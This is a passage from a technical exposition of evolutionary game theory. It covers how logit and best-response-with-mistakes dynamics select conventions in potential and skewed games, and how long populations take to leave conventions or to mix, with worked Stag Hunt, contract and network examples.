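In a potential game, an agent who leaves a best strategy i for j lowers the potential by F_i − F_j, which is also the unlikelihood of the choice. If the agent leaves any other strategy, the potential falls by less than the unlikelihood. A path's total unlikelihood is therefore at least the drop in potential between its ends, and equals that drop if agents leave only best strategies. The most likely path between two conventions runs straight along the edge joining them, and its total unlikelihood is the drop in potential from the first convention to the mixed equilibrium on that edge.

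Their worked example has the payoffs

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Strategy 2 | 2 − q | 6 | 0 |
| Strategy 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |

where q is at least 0 and below 5. The skew equals q, so the game has a potential when q = 0. Its values are then 2.5, 3 and 2.5 at the three conventions, 1.364 at the mixed equilibria of strategies 1 and 2 and of strategies 2 and 3, and 1.25 at the remaining one. Whatever the root, the cheapest tree passes through the two mixed equilibria with potential 1.364. Its cost is the sum of the potentials of the two conventions that are not the root, minus 2 × 1.364. This gives 2.27 for convention 2 and 2.77 for the others. The convention with the highest potential has the cheapest tree because its own potential is the one left out of the sum.

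### How a third strategy changes the selection

Raising q lowers the payoff to strategy 2 against strategy 1 and leaves the other payoffs unchanged. At q = 2, the costs of moving directly along each edge are as follows. Under BRM, the cost equals the share of agents who must err.

| Move | Share who must err | Loss from the first mistake | Cost under logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.538 | 7 | 1.88 |
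| 1 to 3 | 0.500 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.462 | 6 | 1.38 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.545 | 6 | 1.64 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.500 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.455 | 5 | 1.14 |

Under both rules, the path of least resistance leads from convention 1 to 3, from 3 to 2, and from 2 to 1, forming a loop. Deleting the arrow that leaves a convention turns the loop into a tree rooted there, and no other tree with that root has lower total resistance. The selected convention is therefore the one with the greatest resistance to leaving. Under BRM that is convention 1, because leaving it takes mistakes by half the population. Under logit it is convention 2, because although fewer agents have to switch than when leaving convention 1, the first to switch loses 6 instead of 5.

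For general q, the resistance to leaving convention 1 by way of strategy 3 is 1.25 under logit, and the resistance to leaving convention 2 is 18/(11 + q). These are equal at q = 3.4, so logit selects strategy 2 below that value and strategy 1 above it. Under BRM the resistances are 1/2 and 6/(11 + q), so the selection changes at q = 1.

When q is small, the minimum-resistance tree for convention 2 is different, with arrows running directly from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 2. As q rises, the resistance of the direct move from 1 to 2 increases, and the move from 1 to 3 replaces it in the tree. Under logit this happens at q ≈ 0.32, because a higher q raises both the number of mistakes and the loss from each one. Under BRM only the number matters, and the tree for convention 2 would not change until q = 1, when convention 1 is selected anyway.

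Without strategy 3, both rules would select strategy 1 for every q above 1, because strategy 1 would be risk dominant. With strategy 3 available, logit agents settle on strategy 2 for q between 1 and 3.4. They hardly ever play strategy 3 in the long run, and it matters only because they pass through it on the way out of convention 1. This cannot happen in a potential game under logit, since removing a strategy does not change the potential at the other conventions. In a skewed game, however, a modeller who leaves out an apparently irrelevant strategy may get the wrong answer.

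### Paths through the interior

In games with positive skew, the most likely path under logit from 1 to 3, from 3 to 2 or from 2 to 1 always runs along an edge. In the opposite direction, the most likely path may first follow a different edge and then turn into the interior, where it passes through the equilibrium that uses all three strategies.

The move from 1 to 2 in the example shows how an indirect path can have a lower cost. At q = 4, the direct path has a cost of 2.7, since the first agent to switch loses 9 and 60 percent of the population has to follow. Suppose half the population instead switches to strategy 3, at a cost of 1.25. Strategies 1 and 3 now both earn only 3.5, half of what strategy 1 earned at its convention. Agents from both groups can then switch to strategy 2 at a loss that starts at 4.5 and reaches zero once 43 percent play it. This second stage adds a cost of 0.96,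 for a total of 2.21. All three strategies then earn the same, and best responses can take the population to convention 2. If everyone adopted strategy 3 before anyone moved to strategy 2, the total cost would be 2.39.

Sandholm and Staudigl state that paths along the edges are optimal in this game at every q, but their cost formulas imply that the interior path from 1 to 2 has a lower cost once q exceeds about 2.04. The mistake does not affect the thresholds of 1 and 3.4, because no minimum-cost tree uses the move from 1 to 2 at those values of q. Under BRM, entering the interior never lowers a path's cost in this class of games.

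### Two more players

The selected convention can also depend on the exact number of players. Let q = 4.5, and suppose nobody is matched with themselves. With N players, the k-th player to leave convention 2 for strategy 1 loses 6 − 15.5(k − 1)/(N − 1), as long as this is positive. The k-th player to leave convention 1 for strategy 3 loses 5 − 10(k − 1)/(N − 1).

With seven players, the losses in leaving convention 2 are 6, 3.42 and 0.83, which sum to 10.25. The losses in leaving convention 1 are 5, 3.33 and 1.67, which sum to 10. Convention 2 is harder to leave, so logit selects it as noise vanishes. With nine players, the sums are 12.375 for convention 2 and 12.5 for convention 1, so logit selects convention 1. Convention 3 is the easiest to leave in both cases.

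The first mistake adds the same amount to the total unlikelihood in any population, so it makes up a larger share of the total when there are few players, which favours convention 2. The continuous approximation ignores this effect. At q = 4.5 it wrongly gives convention 1 for a population of seven, though convention 1 is correct for all larger populations.

### Games that almost have a potential

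A small departure from a potential game does not change which convention is selected if the convention with the highest potential leads by a wide enough margin. Suppose that no payoff difference at any state changes by more than δ. Under logit, the unlikelihood of each choice then changes by at most δ, and the cost of a path changes by at most δ times the total share of agents who switch along it. With a wide enough lead, the leading convention's tree therefore still has the lowest cost. This bound is conservative because it allows for every change to work against the leading convention at once. In the example, convention 2 leads by 0.5 at q = 0 and remains selected until q = 3.4, although by then the payoff difference between strategies 1 and 2 has changed by as much as 3.4 at some states.

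The same example suggests that exponential protocols can select the same state even when their stationary distributions differ. Under Metropolis and pairwise logit, the cost of switching from i to j is the loss relative to the agent's current strategy, whereas under logit it is the loss relative to the best one. Some paths therefore have a lower cost than under logit, because agents can move from a bad strategy to a mediocre one at no cost. But the first agents to leave a convention are all playing the best strategy, so for them the two losses are equal. For q above 1, the lowest cost of leaving each convention is the same under all three protocols, and the selected state changes at q = 3.4. Such agreement is not guaranteed in general. Sandholm and Staudigl's theorems do not cover Metropolis or pairwise logit, because agents who compare only two strategies may choose one that is better than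 their own but not the best.

### Many strategies, two populations and bargaining

In Sandholm and Staudigl's games, agents are most likely to leave a convention by repeating the same mistake. Hwang and Rey-Bellet prove this for the logit rule in one- and two-population coordination games with any number of strategies, if the games have the marginal bandwagon property. Finding the most likely path then requires comparing only one path for each alternative strategy, instead of searching all paths.

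It is especially useful for contract games between two populations. Let contract i pay a_i to row players and b_i to column players when both choose it. Suppose everyone uses contract i and column players start to switch to j by mistake. Each of them loses b_i, because no row player has moved. Row players follow once a share a_i/(a_i + a_j) of the column players has switched, so the total cost per column player is

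a_i b_i/(a_i + a_j).

If row players make the mistakes instead, the cost is a_i b_i/(b_i + b_j). Mistakes by both populations at once do not lower it below the smaller of these two costs.

Both expressions contain the product a_i b_i, which the Nash bargaining solution maximizes when the two sides get nothing without an agreement. Hwang and Rey-Bellet show that ordinary logit leads to this solution in the Nash demand game, where two players each demand a share of a surplus and receive it if the demands are compatible. In contract games the denominators also matter, so the contract with the highest product need not be selected.

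The three contracts in Naidu and colleagues' example pay the two sides 5 and 60, 12 and 20, and 36 and 1, so the products of the payoffs are 300, 240 and 36. The table shows the lowest total resistance of any tree rooted at each contract under logit, first with all mistakes allowed and then with only intentional mistakes.

| Contract | All mistakes | Intentional mistakes only |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 60 | 3.59 | 12.31 |
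| 12 and 20 | 4.34 | 4.50 |
| 36 and 1 | 7.92 | 15.18 |

Ordinary logit selects the first contract, and logit with intentional mistakes selects the middle one, which is the most equal. Naidu and colleagues found that BRM selects the middle contract without intentional mistakes and the first contract with them.

Under logit, intentional mistakes favour equality because the people who want to change an unequal contract earn little from it and so lose little by trying. Under the first contract, row players risk 5 when they hold out for 12. Under the middle contract, they risk 12 when they hold out for 36, and column players risk 20 when they hold out for 60. Hwang and Rey-Bellet find the same tendency in the demand game, where intentional logit leads to a more equal division than the Nash solution.

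### Players with different stakes

The link between logit and the potential also does not hold in general if players' payoffs are on different scales. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer prove that logit generally fails to select potential maximizers outside the class of exact potential games. The mildest departure from that class is weighted potential games, in which a player's gain from switching equals the change in the potential times a positive constant that may differ between players.

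Suppose two players each choose A or B, and the potential is

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays A | 3 | 0 |
| Player 1 plays B | 1.5 | 2 |

Player 1's payoffs equal these numbers, and player 2's are w times as large. The potential is highest when both play A. If w = 1, the logit rule selects A, because leaving that outcome requires a payoff loss of at least 1.5, while leaving the outcome where both play B requires a loss of only 0.5, since player 2 can switch first and lose little.

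If η stays the same, a larger w makes player 2 less likely to make mistakes. Once w exceeds 3, leaving the B outcome requires a mistake in which player 2 loses more than 1.5 or player 1 loses 2. Leaving the A outcome still requires only a mistake by player 1, who loses 1.5. Logit therefore selects B, even though A has the higher potential. This problem doesn't arise in anonymous populations, because everyone has the same payoff function, but it does when a model has two populations with different stakes. The modeller then has to decide whether each population's noise level should rise with its stakes.

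A generalized ordinal potential is a weaker kind of potential that only has to rise whenever a player gains by switching, so it doesn't measure the size of the gain. In games with such a function, the states that logit selects may not even be Nash equilibria.

### Who revises when

In the standard model, one player revises at a time. Alós-Ferrer and Netzer allow any pattern of revision opportunities, including simultaneous revisions by several players, and identify the stochastically stable states by comparing trees. When several players revise together, the loss assigned to the step is the sum of their individual losses, each calculated against the other players' previous strategies.

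Simultaneous revision can lead players to outcomes that none of them would have chosen. Suppose two players earn 1 each unless both choose B, in which case they earn nothing. This is an exact potential game. If both currently play A, each is indifferent between A and B. If only one player revises at a time, a switch from A to B leaves both still earning 1, and as η goes to zero the players almost never both play B. If both revise at every opportunity, they may switch to B at the same time, even though each is choosing a best response to the other's current strategy. As η goes to zero, they then spend one ninth of the time both playing B.

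When two players revise simultaneously, each player's next choice depends only on the other's last one. Player 1's choices at even dates and player 2's at odd dates therefore form one history, and the remaining choices form another. Within each history, the players revise alternately by the logit rule, so in a potential game each player chooses B as often as under the Gibbs distribution, which here is one third of the time. The two histories never influence each other, so the players' choices at any given date are independent, and both choose B with frequency 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

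Two players who only want to match, with two equally good conventions, would therefore fail to match half the time, however small the noise. If they revised one at a time, they would almost always match when the noise is small. The same separation into two histories occurs on any network made up of two groups with links only between them, such as a square grid. In these cases, the two timings produce very different rates of coordination, even though each person chooses each strategy equally often under both.

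Suppose that every player sometimes revises alone and that, from any combination of strategies, some sequence of best responses by one player at a time leads to a strict equilibrium. Logit then selects only strict equilibria, regardless of which groups of players also revise together. To prove this, take the tree with the smallest total payoff loss among those rooted at a given state that is not a strict equilibrium. Add the best responses that lead from this root to a strict equilibrium, which involve no payoff loss, and delete the old arrows that left the states along the way. One of the deleted arrows left the strict equilibrium, so it had a positive payoff loss. The new tree is rooted at the strict equilibrium and has a smaller total loss, so the original root cannot be selected. The result does not determine which strict equilibrium is selected, and that may still depend on the timing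 of revisions.

### When the population grows first

All of these tree calculations take the noise to zero before the population grows. The opposite order requires a different measure of how unlikely a transition is, because at a fixed noise level every choice, including a mistake, keeps a non-negligible probability. A large population departs from the mean dynamic only if the choices of very many agents jointly deviate from their usual frequencies.

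Sandholm and Staudigl prove a large deviation principle for this case with any number of strategies. Over a short interval, suppose a switch of type z normally occurs in a share ν(z) of revisions, counting a decision to stay as one type. The probability that the shares turn out to be λ(z) instead is roughly exp(−M·R), where M is the number of revisions in the interval and

R = Σ_z λ(z) log(λ(z)/ν(z)).

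The rate for moving in a given direction is the smallest R among all frequencies λ that produce that movement. Adding these rates along a path gives the rate at which the path's probability vanishes as N grows. The principle requires the probability of choosing each strategy to be bounded away from zero.

This cost also depends on the random selection of players who revise. In the small noise limit, a run of revision opportunities that all go to strategy 1 players has zero cost, because its probability does not depend on η. In the large population limit, such a run becomes exponentially unlikely as N grows. This is also why entropy affects the stationary distribution at a fixed noise level.

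For logit in a potential game whose mean dynamic has a single, globally attracting rest point x*, Sandholm and Staudigl solve the problem exactly. The cheapest path from x* to another state y costs

[f(x*) − f(y)]/η + H(x*) − H(y),

where H is the entropy of the population state. The path itself is the one that the mean dynamic would take from y back to x*, run in reverse. Only the limiting game has to be a potential game, so the result applies even where small-population effects destroy detailed balance.

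In one example, drivers choose among three parallel roads with delays of 1 + 8u, 2 + 4u and a constant 4, where u is the share of drivers on the road. At the Nash equilibrium the shares are 0.375, 0.5 and 0.125. Under the logit rule with η = 0.25, the shares at the rest point are 0.356, 0.448 and 0.196, and the probability of finding all N drivers on the first road is roughly e^(−9.3N). With η = 0.1 it is roughly e^(−21.6N). The most common fluctuations move drivers between the third road and the other two, because the third road's delay does not depend on traffic and so does little to counter these shifts.

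If the mean dynamic has several stable rest points, one again has to compare trees, using these new costs on the arrows. Sandholm and Staudigl (2018) leave that step to future work and note that the cost problems seem to have explicit solutions only for two strategies or for logit in potential games. Taking the noise to zero after the population grows should simplify these problems. Sandholm and Staudigl expect the two orders of limits to agree in typical cases, as the limits do for noisy best response rules with two strategies. In 2022, parts of this programme were still conjectures and open problems. For skewed games such as the three-strategy example, the threshold of 17/5 is therefore established only when the noise vanishes before the population grows.

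## How long it takes to reach the long run

The cost of leaving an equilibrium also determines how long a population stays there. Even if one convention has nearly all the stationary weight, a population that starts at another may stay there longer than anyone could observe. Ellison (1993) raised this objection in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, the same year the standard selection results appeared. He argued that history largely determines play over finite horizons if everyone in a large population is equally likely to meet everyone else.

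### Leaving a convention

With two strategies, one can derive the expected exit time from the birth-and-death process. Let k be the number of agents playing strategy 1, and let p_k and q_k be the probabilities that a ring moves the process up or down. Write t_k for the expected number of rings it takes to get from k to k + 1 for the first time. The next ring moves the process up, down or not at all, so

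t_k = 1 + q_k(t_{k−1} + t_k) + (1 − p_k − q_k)t_k,

which simplifies to p_k t_k = 1 + q_k t_{k−1}. Multiplying by μ(k) and using detailed balance, μ(k)q_k = μ(k−1)p_{k−1}, gives

μ(k)p_k t_k = μ(k) + μ(k−1)p_{k−1}t_{k−1}.

Repeating this step down to k = 0 leads to

t_k = [μ(0) + … + μ(k)] / [μ(k)p_k].

The expected exit time is the sum of the t_k. Its largest terms come from the least likely states on the way out, which lie near the mixed equilibrium. Under logit with low noise, such a state has about exp(−NB/η) times the weight of the convention, where B is the barrier, meaning the drop in potential from the convention to the mixed equilibrium. To leading order, the expected exit time is therefore

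exp(NB/η).

Sandholm and Staudigl show that, for any number of strategies, the expected time to move from one equilibrium to any of the others is of order exp(C/η), where C is the minimum cost of a path out. The expected time to reach one particular equilibrium need not follow this rule, because the population may first get stuck at a third equilibrium.

In the Stag Hunt with h = 2 and s = 3, the barrier is 2/3 for the hare convention and 1/6 for the stag convention. The table applies the formula to 100 logit agents with η = 0.25. It also gives the exact expected time until 90 percent of them have switched, with clever payoffs and no self-matching. Time is in revisions per agent.

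| Starting convention | Leading-order estimate | Estimate with entropy | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hare | e^267 ≈ 10^116 | e^206 ≈ 4 × 10^89 | 7 × 10^90 |
| Stag | e^67 ≈ 10^29 | e^8.4 ≈ 4,500 | 81,000 |

The leading-order estimate describes how the exit time grows as η goes to zero, but at η = 0.25 it is far too high because it leaves out the number of ways to make the required mistakes. To leave the stag convention, about 24 of the 100 players must hunt hare at the same time, and there are 8 × 10^22 ways to choose them. Adding η times the entropy to the potential accounts for this, though the estimate is still off by a factor of about 20.

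The objection is still serious with the exact numbers. If hunters reconsidered once a week, they would take about 1,600 years to abandon stag. With 1,000 hunters, the entropy estimate rises to e^84.

### Same long run, different speeds

Direct exponential protocols share a stationary distribution in potential games, but they can approach it at very different speeds. Suppose the commuter with routes of 20, 21 and 23 minutes starts on the slowest one, and η = 1. Under logit, the choice does not depend on the current route, so a single revision gives the stationary probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. A Metropolis commuter considers one alternative at a time, and after one revision is equally likely to be on either of the two faster routes. After two revisions, the probabilities are 0.65, 0.31 and 0.05.

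With only two strategies, Metropolis is faster than logit because each of its switching rates is between one and two times the corresponding logit rate. Hunters leave the stag convention after about 62,000 revisions per agent under Metropolis, compared with 81,000 under logit.

The differences can be much larger for other protocols in the class. Suppose agents respond only to their own payoff and switch at rate exp(−π_i/η). Hare always yields a payoff of 2, so a hare hunter switches only once in about 3,000 units of time, and the stag convention lasts about 180 million units. Under logit, with one revision per agent per unit of time, it lasts 81,000 units.

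### Mixing times

Exit times are measured from one starting point. The mixing time is the number of revisions needed, from any starting point, for the probability of every event to be within 1/4 of its stationary value. Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues proved the first general bounds on the mixing time for logit agents in *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games* (2011).

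Let D be the difference between the highest and lowest values of the potential for the whole population. In a potential game with N players and two strategies each, the mixing time is at most of order

N · exp(D/η) · (D/η + N log 2).

The proof compares the process with one in which players choose at random. The mixing time comes close to this bound in some games, such as those with two equally high potential maxima separated by states of the lowest potential, but in other games the bound is very loose. For the 100 stag hunters, the bound is of order e^278 revisions, whereas the actual mixing time is about 11 million. The stationary distribution puts nearly all its weight on the hare convention, so the process only has to get there from the stag convention, not cross the higher barrier back.

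If every player has a dominant strategy, the mixing time stays bounded as the noise falls. With m strategies per player, a revising player chooses the dominant one with probability at least 1/m, whatever the others do. Once all N players have revised, the probability that they all play their dominant strategies is at least m^(−N). Auletta and colleagues use this to show that the mixing time is at most of order m^N · N log N at every noise level.

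The mixing time can still be long. In one example, everyone earns 0 if all play strategy 0, and −1 otherwise. Strategy 0 is weakly dominant because it never does worse than another strategy, but a player gains from it only if everyone else already plays it. With 20 players, two strategies and low noise, the mixing time is at least 260,000 revisions.

For engineers it may be enough to get close to the highest potential. Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, bound the time until the expected potential is within ε of its maximum, for any potential game whose payoffs and potential lie between 0 and 1. With A ≥ 4 actions per player, the number of revisions is, up to logarithmic factors,

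N²A⁵ · (A^N/ε)^(1/max{ε, Δ}),

where Δ is the gap between the highest and second-highest values of the potential. Once ε is below Δ, the bound grows only polynomially in 1/ε, whereas earlier bounds for special cases grew exponentially. A similar bound holds for agents who compare their current action with one random alternative, as under pairwise logit.

The result describes how the time scales but is of little use as an estimate. For ten players with four actions each, one best outcome and ε = Δ = 0.1, the full theorem guarantees success only after more than e^700 revisions, although there are about a million joint actions to check. Maddux and colleagues consider exponential growth in N unavoidable in general, because finding a near-maximizer of an arbitrary potential is NP-complete. If players are interchangeable, the bound becomes polynomial in N. The polynomial bound is consistent with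 the exponential exit times in the Stag Hunt because it applies to potentials that stay between 0 and 1, while the total potential in the Stag Hunt varies over a range that grows with N.

### Selection with more noise

Selection can be fast if the noise is high enough that the inferior convention is no longer a rest point of the mean dynamic. *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection* (Kreindler and Young, 2011) studies logit agents who all start with a status quo and can switch to an innovation. Two partners each earn 1 if they coordinate on the status quo, 1 + α if they coordinate on the innovation, and nothing if they mismatch. Selection counts as fast if the expected number of revisions per agent until a majority adopts the innovation stays bounded as the population size N grows.

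If η is at least 1/2, selection is fast for every positive α. At η = 1/2, an agent surrounded by the status quo tries the innovation by mistake 12 percent of the time. For lower η, Kreindler and Young show that selection is fast if

α > η(e^(1/η − 1) + 4 − e) − 2.

With an initial error rate of 10 percent, the innovation must be about 9 percent better than the status quo. At 5 percent it must be about 81 percent better, and at 1 percent its payoff must be about seven times as large. At error rates of about 5 percent, waiting times for sufficiently good innovations are typically 20 to 50 revisions per agent.

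The result also applies to the Stag Hunt, with stag as the status quo. A hunter who deviates alone loses 2 when the convention is hare and 1 when it is stag, so hare's relative advantage α is 1. The formula guarantees fast selection for η above 0.326, close to the exact threshold of 0.321 at which the stag rest point disappears. At η = 0.4, half of a large population hunts hare after about 5.6 revisions per agent, compared with a wait of 81,000 revisions at η = 0.25. The share hunting hare eventually reaches 99 percent at η = 0.4.

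Fast selection to a majority is a weaker prediction than stochastic stability, because behaviour may not concentrate on one equilibrium. With η = 1/2 and an innovation that is 10 percent better, the population settles with about 79 percent using the innovation and the rest using the status quo.

With three or more strategies, too much noise also prevents selection, because it spreads agents almost evenly over all strategies. *Fast convergence in evolutionary models* (Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof, 2016) therefore requires a population both to reach the predicted set quickly and to leave it slowly. It shows that a population meets both conditions if the probability of choosing a strategy exceeds that strategy's share by at least c whenever the share is at or below some threshold. The expected time to exceed the threshold is then at most 1/c revisions per agent. In the Stag Hunt at η = 0.4,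 the expected time for hare to reach a majority is at most about 21 revisions per agent.

Consider a coordination game in which matching on the three strategies pays 4, 1 and 1. Their results imply the following:

| Noise level η | Result |
|---|---|
| below 0.147 | the population can get stuck at an inferior convention |
| from 0.4 to 2 | a majority quickly adopts the best strategy |
| above 4.5 | the best strategy does not quickly reach a majority |

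The gaps between these ranges are cases that the sufficient conditions do not cover. If the payoffs of the conventions are too similar, no noise level produces fast selection of a majority.

### Interaction with neighbours

In Ellison's other setting, agents interact with small sets of neighbours, and evolutionary forces can act quickly. Suppose the stag hunters are on a ring and each earns the average payoff from matches with two neighbours. A hunter with one neighbour of each type expects 1.5 from stag and 2 from hare, so hare is the best response. Two adjacent hare hunters therefore have no reason to switch back, and the stag hunters on either side do better by joining them. The block of hare hunters grows in both directions, while a pair of stag hunters among hare hunters would disappear.

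Blocks of hare hunters form independently around the ring, so the waiting time does not grow with the population. For logit agents with η = 0.25, a rough calculation suggests that half the ring hunts hare after about ten revisions per agent. With random matching, 100 agents need 81,000 revisions each.

Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, extend the analysis to arbitrary networks. In their model, logit agents earn the sum of their payoffs from all neighbours. Suppose agents switch to the risk-dominant strategy one at a time, in some order. Each stage has a value equal to the number of links between agents who have switched and those who have not, minus an amount for each switched agent that reflects the strategy's advantage. The difficulty of the order is the highest of these values. Γ is the difficulty of the easiest order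 for the part of the network that is slowest to switch. As the noise level η approaches zero, the time to reach the risk-dominant convention is roughly exp(2Γ/η), with payoffs in suitable units.

On a ring, a growing block never has more than two links to the outside, so Γ stays bounded however many agents there are. Γ is also bounded on grids and other networks where agents link only to nearby agents. In random networks where every agent has the same number of neighbours, Γ grows in proportion to N unless the risk-dominant strategy has a large advantage, because any sizeable group has many links to outsiders. Adding enough long-distance links to a grid has the same effect. Conventions can therefore spread more slowly in well-connected populations, unlike diseases, which spread fastest there.

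Kreindler and Young note that Montanari and Saberi's method requires very low noise, so the waiting time is very long even when it does not depend on N. Ellison's ring is fast at a small but fixed noise level, but some agents then keep making mistakes, and if neither strategy is risk dominant, the population may never settle on one convention. Auletta and colleagues show that in that case the mixing time on a ring is at most of order N log N · exp(2δ/η), where δ is the loss from failing to match one neighbour. But in the distribution the process reaches, different groups of neighbours make different choices. On the earlier ring of 100 agents, for example, about 12 links join agents who choose differently.

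Convergence can be fast even when some interaction is not local. Ellison and colleagues study a ring on which agents respond to two neighbours and two randomly chosen members of the population. The risk-dominant strategy is the best response if at least two of these four play it. If agents make mistakes with a fixed probability ε above 6.5 percent, the population quickly reaches a state in which a share of more than 1 − 1.5ε plays that strategy. At ε = 0.07, this lower bound is about 90 percent.

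For large enough payoff gains, selection is fast on any network without isolated agents. Kreindler and Young (2012), in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, prove that if the initial error rate is at least 5 percent and the innovation is at least 150 percent better than the status quo, the expected time until a majority adopts it is below 80 revisions per agent. Their agents respond to the proportion of neighbours who have adopted, not the number. The theorem does not cover small improvements, for which network structure can still determine the outcome.

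### Lowering the noise over time

Starting with high noise and reducing it gradually might combine fast selection with concentration on one equilibrium. Simulated annealing, an optimization method named after the slow cooling of metal, does this with the Metropolis rule. Suppose the noise level after t revisions is η_t = c/log t. The chance of leaving a convention with barrier B around that time is then roughly

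exp(−NB/η_t) = t^(−NB/c).

If c is smaller than NB, the sum of these chances is finite, and the population may stay at the wrong convention forever. If c is at least NB, the sum is infinite and the population eventually leaves. Bruce Hajek proved a general version of this condition in 1988. Maddux and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Tatarenko that gives an asymptotic convergence rate for log-linear learning with time-varying noise.

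A cooling schedule slow enough to guarantee success can take as long as the wait it was meant to avoid. For the 100 stag hunters, NB is about 16.7, so η falls to 0.25 only after e^67 revisions. Faster cooling works well in this game, because at η = 0.4 the population leaves the stag convention within a few revisions per agent and stays at hare as the noise falls. Engineers can impose such a schedule on all agents at once. Laboratory subjects made fewer mistakes over time, but nothing ensures that people's noise falls at the right pace.

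Fast cooling can also select an equilibrium other than the stochastically stable one. In the nonlinear Stag Hunt, where hare pays 2 and stag pays 7x² when a share x of the population hunts stag, logit selects stag as noise vanishes. At η = 2, however, the mean dynamic takes a large population to about 38 percent stag hunters from any starting point. Hare pays more at an even split, so the mean dynamic then keeps the stag share below one half at every noise level. If the noise then falls quickly, everyone ends up hunting hare.
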